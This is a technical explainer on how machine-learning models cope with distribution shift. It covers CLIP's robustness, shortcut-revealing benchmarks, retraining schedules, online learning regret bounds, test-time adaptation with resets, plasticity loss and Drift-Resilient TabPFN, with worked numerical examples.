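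A second experiment removed most of the language from training. Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on 15 million varied web pictures without any text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted pictures, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same 15 million pictures with their captions. The two had similar effective robustness. Losses similar to CLIP's also made little or no difference to effective robustness when other researchers used them to train networks on ImageNet alone.

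The wording of the phrases changed effective robustness in some tests, but only by making the model much less accurate. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect, which is a good reason to consider effective robustness together with accuracy.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the training images explains nearly all of CLIP's advantage. The experiments support this well but don't show why diversity helps. Varied images might teach a network more general features, or the web images might already include the supposedly new conditions.

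### Web data and the "new" conditions

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the second possibility in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). Several popular robustness tests ask a model to recognise objects in sketches, paintings and other renditions, which are rare in ImageNet but common on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. The classifiers found at least 16 million renditions in a collection of 200 million web pictures.

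An earlier study had removed close copies of the test pictures from this collection, and CLIP still did well. At least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were renditions, however, so a model trained on them had still seen millions of drawings of other things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million pictures with and without renditions. They also removed misplaced pictures from the tests. The average accuracies were:

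| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on them by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on photographs. The true effect may be slightly larger, because up to about 2% of the "photographs" may have been something else. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so adding photographs within this range didn't close the gap.

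Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Pretraining may therefore reduce the amount of new data needed after a shift, even when it can't replace that data.

It is crucial for a team facing drift to know whether a model like CLIP generalises to a new kind of data or has seen it before, though this doesn't matter to a team that only wants to recognise sketches. Web data can cover another country, another camera or the return of an earlier fashion, because examples exist before training begins. It can't cover a fraud method that nobody has invented yet, and few companies publish their payment records anyway.

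### How fine-tuning can undo the gain

Many teams fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on labelled data for their own task. Fang and colleagues cite work by Andreassen and others, who found that effective robustness falls almost continuously during fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning is usually ERM on a narrow dataset, so it rewards any shortcut in that dataset.

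Fine-tuning can reduce a pretrained model's effective robustness and still make it more accurate on shifted data. Suppose ordinary models lose 12 points in a shift, and a pretrained model scores 70% before the shift and 64% after it. Fine-tuning raises these scores to 80% and 68%. Effective robustness falls from 6 points to 0, but accuracy on the shifted data rises by 4 points. If the fine-tuned model had scored only 60% after the shift, the original pretrained model would have been the better choice for that data.

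One way to limit the damage is to freeze the pretrained network and train only a small classifier on top, although the frozen encoders in *Drift Happens* still lost accuracy on later portraits. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) presents another method, WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. In tests on six additional shifts, WiSE-FT consistently improved results on the shifted data with no loss on the original distribution.

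Pretraining also makes progress in fine-tuning harder to judge. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues note in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) that methods built on web-scale models score dramatically better on benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether the fine-tuning methods themselves are improving.

### Benchmarks in which shortcuts still work

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the usual tests don't include shifts that make shortcuts harmful. If so, these tests can't show that harmful shortcuts are rare, even when better in-distribution accuracy nearly always brings better accuracy after a shift.

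The colour and shape example shows how the choice of test can produce the line. In training, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and shape 75%. Imagine a range of models, each of which follows colour on a share c of the pictures, chosen at random, and shape on the rest. Their in-distribution accuracy is 0.75 + 0.15c. If colour agrees with the label at a rate p in the test data, their accuracy there is 0.75 + (p − 0.75)c. Each extra point of in-distribution accuracy therefore changes the test accuracy by

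(p − 0.75) / 0.15 points.

If p is 80%, each extra point of accuracy in training raises test accuracy by a third of a point. The models that rely most on colour lose the most accuracy in the test, but they still score highest, and the test shows accuracy on the line. If p is 10%, each extra point in training lowers test accuracy by 4.3 points. A benchmark can contain a strong shortcut and a shift that weakens it, and the models that use the shortcut can still score highest.

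Salaudeen and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on a shortcut, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They found that most of the leading datasets still show accuracy on the line, and call such datasets misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the datasets came from DomainBed and a similar collection, WILDS. This further supports the view that specialised training methods failed to beat ERM partly because the tests didn't suit them.

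Stanford HAI also describes a dangerous shortcut, in which a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The model would score well on a test that includes treated patients who still have tubes, but the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on its purpose. If changes in the real world seldom reverse a shortcut, a benchmark with accuracy on the line may represent ordinary use quite well. How often reversals happen can't be determined from the theory. Using only datasets without accuracy on the line would be a good way to compare how well methods resist shortcuts, but it would exaggerate how often ordinary training fails. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which change real conditions without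 a researcher choosing what breaks.

### Failures that the average hides

A dataset can also have accuracy on the line overall and a reversed relation in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method, OODSelect, to search for such parts:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same training data and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
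2. Record which shifted test cases each model gets right.
3. Give every test case a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent so that higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower accuracy on the weighted cases. A penalty keeps the total weight close to a chosen number of cases.
4. Check the selected cases with models that played no part in the selection.

The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation below −0.3 between the two accuracies:

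| Task | Models | Shifted test cases | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality in chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments online | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours in tissue slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in pictures from four collections | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumours in tissue slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
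| Animals seen by wildlife cameras | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in artistic styles (PACS) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the test cases and −0.60 over the selected 77%. Both figures can be correct because the models can differ much more on the remaining 23%. Suppose one model scores 75% on the selected cases and 60% on the rest, while a second model, with higher in-distribution accuracy, scores 73% and 90%. The second model is ahead overall, by 77% to 72%, although it is less accurate on the selected cases, which make up most of the test set.

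The same arithmetic limits how much harm the overall score can hide. If a model does at least as well overall, its average loss on the 77% can be no more than 0.3 times its gain on the other 23%. A 30-point gain there could offset a loss of up to 9 points. A correlation of −0.60 measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far, so the loss could be 2 points or 9. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes some of the best models at one hospital as the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, but a ranking can reverse even when the differences in performance are small.

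A search through so many possible subsets could find a reversed relation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks for this. In random subsets, the correlation stayed strongly positive. Among the cases that models most often got wrong, it was near zero, so the method was not simply selecting difficult or mislabelled cases. The reversal also held when the models used for selection and for checking had entirely different designs, though its strength changed.

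It is less clear what the selected cases have in common. In the X-rays, one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the selected cases (68%) than in the full test set (61%), while the share of patients with no abnormality was almost the same. This comparison was possible because the dataset included patient information, but most of the other datasets had no comparable information. For three sets of ordinary pictures, the researchers had AI models describe the differences, but judged the descriptions, such as "extreme weather conditions", neither consistent nor robust. The evidence that the subsets are stable is therefore better than the evidence for any particular shortcut.

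In the preprint's abstract, the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of combining different cases, but in the abstract Salaudeen and colleagues published at NeurIPS, it only "can be" one. The weaker general claim fits the results better, since PACS has a reversed subset of only 6%.

These experiments provide little evidence about the largest pretrained models. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without further training, in-distribution accuracy correlated positively with accuracy on the selected subsets, with coefficients from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness. Both sets of images may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data. The subsets also came from the mistakes of other networks. SpuriVerse, by contrast, started from GPT-4o's mistakes and found shortcuts that caused errors in every vision-language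 model tested.

### Language models after the training cutoff

The online comments show that the problem extends to text, at least for models from BERT to GPT-2. Larger language models learn from far more varied text, but their training data end at a cutoff date. Changes in facts after that date are a form of concept shift. For example, after a subscription's price changes, a customer may ask an assistant the same question about what it costs, but the right answer is now different. More training text from before the cutoff can't supply the new price.

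A retrieval system can search a current collection of documents and add what it finds to the prompt. The model then no longer depends on a link between question and answer that it learned in training. It has to read the answer from a document, and that skill doesn't go out of date when a fact such as a price changes.

Retrieval corrects an outdated answer only if the system finds the right document and the model reads it correctly. Suppose the answers to 10% of customers' questions have changed since the training cutoff. If the system finds the right document for 80% of these questions, and the model reads it correctly 90% of the time, it answers 72% of them correctly, and errors from outdated facts fall from 10% of all questions to 2.8%. Retrieval can also add errors. If irrelevant or old documents cause wrong answers to 2% of the other questions, that adds errors on 1.8% of all questions.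 Retrieval also depends on someone having written the document, and nobody is likely to have written one about a type of fraud that no investigator has noticed.

Examples in the prompt can help when the rule has changed and no document explains the change. A fraud team could show a language model 20 recent payments with their outcomes and ask it whether the next one is fraudulent. The model's general knowledge may help it find a plausible pattern. But 20 examples hold no more information in a prompt than in a training set, and a sample that small can easily miss a rare new type of fraud. Continued training on newer data can use many more cases, but only once they have been labeled.

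### Success on unfamiliar puzzles

Some benchmarks use tasks meant to be unfamiliar to any model. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives a system small interactive puzzles without explaining the rules, so the system has to work them out by acting and watching what happens. A high score would be evidence against the idea that large pretrained models can only repeat solutions from their training data. But if developers had trained the model on similar puzzles, the score could have the same explanation as CLIP's success with sketches.

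A rise in the best score from one year to the next would show how quickly developers can replace a model with a better one. Measuring the effects of drift would require following one model while its environment changed. The puzzles are also easier to handle than drift because their rules stay fixed while the system explores and each action has an immediate, visible result, whereas fraud labels arrive late.

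An unfamiliar puzzle also looks unfamiliar, which gives the system a cue that it has to explore. Under pure concept shift, as in the gift-card example, nothing in the input would prompt even a very capable model to reconsider its answer.

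## Updating models after deployment

Because no preparation covers every change, teams also update models that are already in use. The methods differ in the labels, computing power and time they need:

| Method | Labels from the new period | Computation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | A batch for each retraining | A training run each time | Until the next scheduled date |
| Retraining after an alarm | A batch for each retraining, and more if the alarm monitors errors | A training run after each alarm | Until the alarm sounds and labels arrive |
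| Online learning | A steady stream | One small step per label | As long as each label takes |
| Test-time adaptation | None | One small step per batch of inputs | One batch |
| Training in advance on simulated drift | Few or none, if earlier labelled data show the trend | One very large training run, then seconds per task | Almost none |

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Frequent retraining keeps a model current, but each new model costs money to train and check. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) therefore aims to minimise the combined cost of retraining and of the model's mistakes. Suppose each retraining costs $2,000, and the extra mistakes of an ageing model cost $10 a day more with each day that passes. If a company retrains every τ days, its average daily cost is

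2,000/τ + 5τ,

which is lowest at 20 days, when it comes to $200. If the environment changes four times as fast, the best interval falls to 10 days and the daily cost rises to $400. This assumes that each retraining brings the model fully up to date. A company with few labels can't achieve that by retraining more often, because its best training window still has to reach back to older cases.

Böther, Robroek and colleagues (2023), in *Modyn*, measured this trade-off on the yearbook portraits. They repeatedly fine-tuned a network on the portraits added since its last update, and scored each period with the most recent model available at the time. Some policies retrained at fixed intervals. Others retrained when a drift alarm detected a change in the pictures:

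| Policy | Retrainings | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 75 | 93.1% |
| Every three years | 26 | 92.8% |
| Alarm with an automatic threshold | 14 | 92.7% |
| Alarm with a fixed threshold, one-day window | 8 | 90.1% |
| Alarm with a fixed threshold, five-day window | 3 | 88% |

The automatic threshold raised an alarm when the measured drift was higher than nearly all of the previous 15 readings. Compared with retraining every year, it needed four fifths fewer retrainings and scored 0.4 points lower. But retraining every five years (about 15 retrainings) also reached 92.4%, so the alarm was only slightly better than a well-chosen schedule. Its main advantage is that nobody had to know the right interval beforehand.

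Böther and colleagues also tried retraining whenever accuracy fell below a threshold. A threshold of 80% worked better than 85% because it delayed one retraining slightly, and the model trained later turned out to be more accurate. On a collection of about two million research preprints, lowering the threshold from 75% to 70% reduced the number of retrainings from 154 to 12.

The experiments assume that labels are available as soon as a policy triggers retraining, but a fraud team may not have labels to train on until long after an input-based alarm goes off. More frequent updates can still be valuable where labels arrive quickly. Böther and colleagues cite the food delivery company Grubhub, whose purchase rate rose by 20% when it retrained a model daily instead of weekly.

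A team can also save computation by training on fewer cases. On the portraits, training on the half about which the network was least certain gave an average accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 92.3% for all the data. On photographs of 6,404 landmarks, the best way of choosing half the data lowered accuracy from 51.5% to 44%. (Here an answer counted as correct if the right landmark was among the network's top five guesses.)

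### Online learning and dynamic regret

An online learner updates its model after every label instead of waiting for a batch. The standard method is online gradient descent. After each case, it moves the parameters a small step in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that case:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η g_t,

where g_t is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. If a step takes the parameters outside their allowed range, the method moves them back to the nearest allowed point.

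Researchers often judge a learner that updates after deployment by comparing its total loss with that of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. This standard can be too easy in a changing environment. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 0 for the first half of the cases and 1 for the second half, and the extra loss is the squared distance from the best value. The best fixed choice is 0.5, which gives an extra loss of 0.25 on every case. A learner could match this standard by always using 0.5, even though 0.5 is never the best value.

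Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, instead compared the learner with the best parameters at each moment. The difference is the dynamic regret,

Σ E[f_t(θ_t)] − Σ f_t(θ_t*),

where f_t(θ) is the expected loss at time t and θ_t* is the value that minimises it. No learner can keep this small if the environment can change without limit, so Besbes and colleagues set a budget V_T for the total change. For each step, they take the largest change in expected loss over all possible parameters. The sum of these changes must be at most V_T. The budget allows a few large shocks, many small changes, or any mixture.

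They proved that for convex losses, the lowest regret any learner can guarantee is of order

V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3).

Their simplest method for achieving this rate restarts online gradient descent every B cases. Within each block, the regret against the best fixed parameters is of order √B, so the total over all blocks is of order T/√B. The best fixed parameters are also out of date for part of each block, which adds at most 2BV_T over all blocks. The sum of the two terms is smallest when B is about (T/V_T)^(2/3).

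With 8,000 cases, a budget V_T of 8 and all constants set to one, the blocks are 100 cases long and the regret is 800, or 0.1 per case. If the budget is 64, the blocks shrink to 25 cases and the regret doubles to 0.2 per case. Regret per case follows the same cube-root law as for training windows, with V_T/T as the drift rate. Strongly convex losses allow a lower regret, of order √(V_T T), which is about 0.03 per case with a budget of 8.

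Gradient descent with a constant step size proportional to (V_T/T)^(1/3) achieves the same rate for convex losses without restarts. Many standard versions use steps that shrink over time, which helps them settle on an answer in a stable environment but can leave them unable to follow a later change.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The loss must be convex in the parameters. Logistic regression meets this condition, but neural networks generally don't.
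- The parameters must lie in a bounded set, the losses and gradients must be bounded, and the best parameters must stay a minimum distance from the edge of the set.
- The gradient from each case must be correct on average. If a fraud team labels only the payments its model rates as riskiest, its gradients describe those payments and not payments in general.
- Feedback must arrive before the next decision. Fraud labels that take ten days to arrive don't meet this condition.
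- The budget must grow more slowly than the number of cases if the regret per case is to approach zero. Under steady drift the two grow in proportion, so some regret per case always remains.

The learner also needs a good estimate of V_T to choose its block length or step size. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) removes this requirement for a learner that observes only a noisy value of its own loss. Its bound depends on V_T and T in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors, but the main term also grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the bound is of little use for large models.

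### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation needs no labels at all. It adjusts a deployed model on the inputs it receives, and the best-known method is TENT, introduced in *Tent* (2020). Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature z:

z′ = γ (z − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned parameters. An ordinary network keeps the μ and σ it computed in training. TENT works as follows:

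1. Discard the old values of μ and σ.
2. For each batch of new pictures, compute μ and σ from that batch and make predictions.
3. Adjust γ and β slightly to reduce the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each class.
4. Use the adjusted γ and β for the next batch.

Recomputing the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature can undo a simple covariate shift. If fog lowers a feature by the same amount in every picture, subtracting the new mean removes the effect. Reducing the entropy of the predictions makes them more confident, which helps if most of them are right.

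TENT updates a network to lower the entropy of its predictions, without using the correct labels. With two classes, let s be the log-odds of the first class and p its probability. The slope of the entropy with respect to s is −s·p(1 − p), so a step that lowers entropy raises a positive s and lowers a negative one. If the network gives a picture of a cat a 60% chance of being a dog, adaptation on that picture pushes the chance of a dog higher. A network that puts every picture in the same class with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, so a useless classifier can satisfy TENT's objective.

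Unbalanced batches can start this process. Suppose a feature averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, and the network classifies anything above 0 as a cat. In a balanced batch the mean is 0, and the network misclassifies 2% of the cats. If 90% of the pictures show cats, the mean is 0.8. Subtracting it moves the cats' average to 0.2, and the network now classifies 34% of them as dogs. A camera pointed at one cat for a minute would produce a batch of only cat pictures, and the network would classify half of them as dogs. TENT then increases the network's confidence in such mistakes.

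Small batches have a similar problem because their means vary more by chance. In the same example, the mean of a batch has a standard error of 0.14 with 64 pictures and 0.56 with four.

### Periodic resets

A short test can hide the resulting collapse. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a much longer one, with 7.5 million distorted ImageNet pictures in each run. Each picture had two distortions, such as blur and noise, and one gradually faded out as the other grew stronger. The researchers kept the difficulty constant within each run, so a fall in accuracy would come from the adaptation method. They say that a method has collapsed if it is less accurate than the original network without adaptation. These are average accuracies for one standard network:

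| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New μ and σ for each batch, nothing else | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| TENT | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA reduces entropy too, but it skips uncertain predictions and those similar to earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original parameters. CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of the weights at every step. RDumb is ETA, except that it resets the whole network to its original state every 1,000 batches.

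The reset works because ETA adapts quickly and decays slowly. In separate tests, it reached its best accuracy after about 200 batches, so a network that is reset every 1,000 batches spends most of its time near its best. The reset interval had little effect on accuracy. On the data used to choose the interval, accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 batches, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000.

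Simple resets therefore did at least as well as more elaborate protection in this comparison. However, one of the nine networks tested on the hard level did worse with RDumb (8.0%) than without adaptation (9.3%).

Later papers have tried to improve on fixed resets. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single interval is likely to suit every case. RDumb's average accuracy already includes those drops, but they could still matter to a user who needs reliable answers at all times. The paper reports comparable accuracy from its own method without tuning. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only part of the network, and only when the risk of collapse seems high, to preserve useful knowledge that a full reset would erase. They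 report better results on long tests, particularly under difficult shifts.

All these methods rely on the network's existing answers being mostly right. If small gift-card purchases turn from genuine to fraudulent while the inputs stay the same, reducing entropy makes a fraud model more certain that they are genuine.

### Forgetting earlier conditions

Updating with labels avoids that problem but can erase what a model learned before. Suppose a model tracks a fraud rate by moving its estimate 1% of the way towards each new outcome. After 700 more cases, everything it learned earlier has a combined weight of 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. If an unusual rate from last December returns this December, the model will have to learn it again.

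Neural networks also forget when they train only on recent data. In Böther and colleagues' experiments, networks updated on later yearbook portraits became inaccurate on the earliest ones. The effect was stronger on the landmark photographs, because many landmarks appeared mostly in a single year. Each network did well on landmarks from its own year and poorly on those from other years.

Forgetting matters only if old conditions return, and tests that use only later data don't measure it. When Iovine and colleagues compared methods on satellite images, none had a longer average stability horizon than ordinary fine-tuning. Two of the other methods were designed to limit forgetting by penalising changes to parameters that had been important earlier. This shows that a model can stay useful for later years without such protection, but not how well it would handle a return to earlier conditions.

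A company that expects old conditions to return can keep some old data and mix them into later training, or keep the old models. Choosing among old models takes few labels. With 700 labelled cases drawn at random, a team can estimate the error rates of twelve stored models to within 6.6 percentage points each, with 95% confidence in all twelve estimates together. That is accurate enough to find a model from an earlier December that is clearly better than the current one, but the stored models won't help if this December is unlike any earlier period.

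### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving networks a long sequence of tasks. In each task, the network had to tell apart two kinds of ImageNet picture, such as cats and houses. It trained on examples of both, was tested on new pictures of both, and then moved on to another pair. The tasks didn't get harder on average, so a fall in test accuracy would mean that the network had become worse at learning.

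Networks scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy with ordinary training was close to or below that of a linear model. This decline occurred with many network designs and settings, although these affected when it began.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same kinds. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds it had become a disadvantage, and with all 100 the continually trained network's accuracy was 5% lower than the new one's. Forgetting can't explain the lower accuracy, because training continued on the old kinds as well.

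The ReLU units described earlier, which compute max(0, a·x + b), are part of the explanation. If training makes b so low that the output is zero for every input, small changes to a and b don't affect the loss. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent can't make the unit active again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two other mechanisms from earlier research: weights that keep growing, and internal features that become too similar. Not all three need to occur together.

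Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation as a remedy, which gives a tiny share of the least-used units new random weights at each training step. It kept accuracy high throughout the sequence of picture pairs and removed the disadvantage in the second experiment. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases. Several popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the problem worse.

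Continual backpropagation might increase forgetting. It could replace a unit that looks unused in July because the unit is useful only in December. The experiments on learning ability didn't test whether a network remembers conditions that are absent for a long time.

Making a network larger seems to delay plasticity loss but not prevent it. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on a series of languages and tested how well they could still learn Vietnamese. Models of every size lost some plasticity. The loss began later in larger models, but doubling a model's size delayed it by less than a factor of two. The loss also appeared when the mix of languages stayed constant. These models are far smaller than today's leading language models, so we can infer little from the results about when those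 would be affected.

A company with a small fraud model can avoid loss of plasticity by training a new model from scratch for each update. Dohare and colleagues note that retraining a large language model this way can cost millions of dollars, so there is much more reason to continue training the old one.

### Learning from simulated drift

Another approach uses simulated data to prepare a model to learn from real data that drifts. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on about 31 million simulated tables. A team then supplies a table of labelled cases with their dates, and the new cases to classify. The network processes all of them in one pass and returns predictions without changing its weights.

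Each simulated table came from a random structural causal model, in which every variable depends on its causes and random noise. Some variables served as inputs and one as the outcome. A second random model used the date to change the strength of a few causal links. Depending on which links changed, this could produce covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or a mixture. The network trained on earlier cases from each table and had to predict later ones, so it learned to find trends and continue them.

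This can make a small sample more useful. Suppose a company has 25 labelled alerts from each of four months, and about half of each month's alerts are frauds. It wants to predict next month's fraud rate, which changes by the same amount b every month. Let v be the variance of one month's estimate, here 0.5 × 0.5/25, or 0.01. Three simple forecasts have these expected squared errors:

- The average of all four months: 0.25v + 6.25b².
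- The latest month alone: v + b².
- A straight line through the four months: 1.5v.

The average is best if the rate changes by less than 3.8 percentage points a month, the latest month is best between 3.8 and 7.1 points, and the line is best above that. The company can't measure b precisely from 100 cases, so it needs a prior expectation of how fast rates change. Drift-Resilient TabPFN learns this expectation by training on simulated tables. The training approximates Bayesian inference, which weights the possible trends by how common they were in the simulations and how well they fit the new data.

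Helli and colleagues tested the network on eight synthetic datasets and ten real ones. They trained on the earlier part of each dataset and tested on the later part. The baselines included boosted trees and the ordinary TabPFN, whose simulated tables didn't drift:

| Later data | Measure | Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Accuracy | 75.4% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic | AUC | 0.844 | 0.749 |
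| Synthetic | Calibration error | 12.6 points | 16.4 points |
| Real | Accuracy | 73.6% | 71.2% |
| Real | AUC | 0.822 | 0.820 |
| Real | Calibration error | 6.2 points | 8.3 points |

The abstract reports that accuracy rose from 68.8% to 74.4% across the synthetic and real datasets combined, but most of that gain comes from the synthetic data. On the real data, the difference in AUC is well within the margin of error. Boosted trees reached at most 0.80, so most of the lead over them came from the ordinary TabPFN rather than the simulated drift. The gains in accuracy and calibration are more promising. Helli and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on real data partly to weaker shifts and partly to real changes being more complex and harder to extrapolate.

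Using only the latest data can make a model worse when there are few cases. In the same experiment, training CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, on only the last period lowered its AUC on the real datasets from 0.79 to 0.75. On the synthetic datasets, where the shifts were stronger, it raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.68. Training on all the data, with the date of each case as an input, raised it further, to 0.73.

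Training and prediction together took an average of 10.9 seconds, and users didn't have to tune any settings. But computation grows with the square of the number of cases, so the method suits small tables. The researchers had to shrink some of the real datasets to use them.

Its success also depends on real drift resembling the simulated drift. Helli and colleagues acknowledge that real changes may be more complex than a few shifting causal links. Suppose the fraud rate for phone purchases has been 1%, 2% and 3% over the past three months. A network trained mostly on steady trends would predict about 4% for the next month. If the criminals then switched to laptops and the rate for phone purchases fell back to 1%, a model that kept predicting last month's 3% would have been closer.
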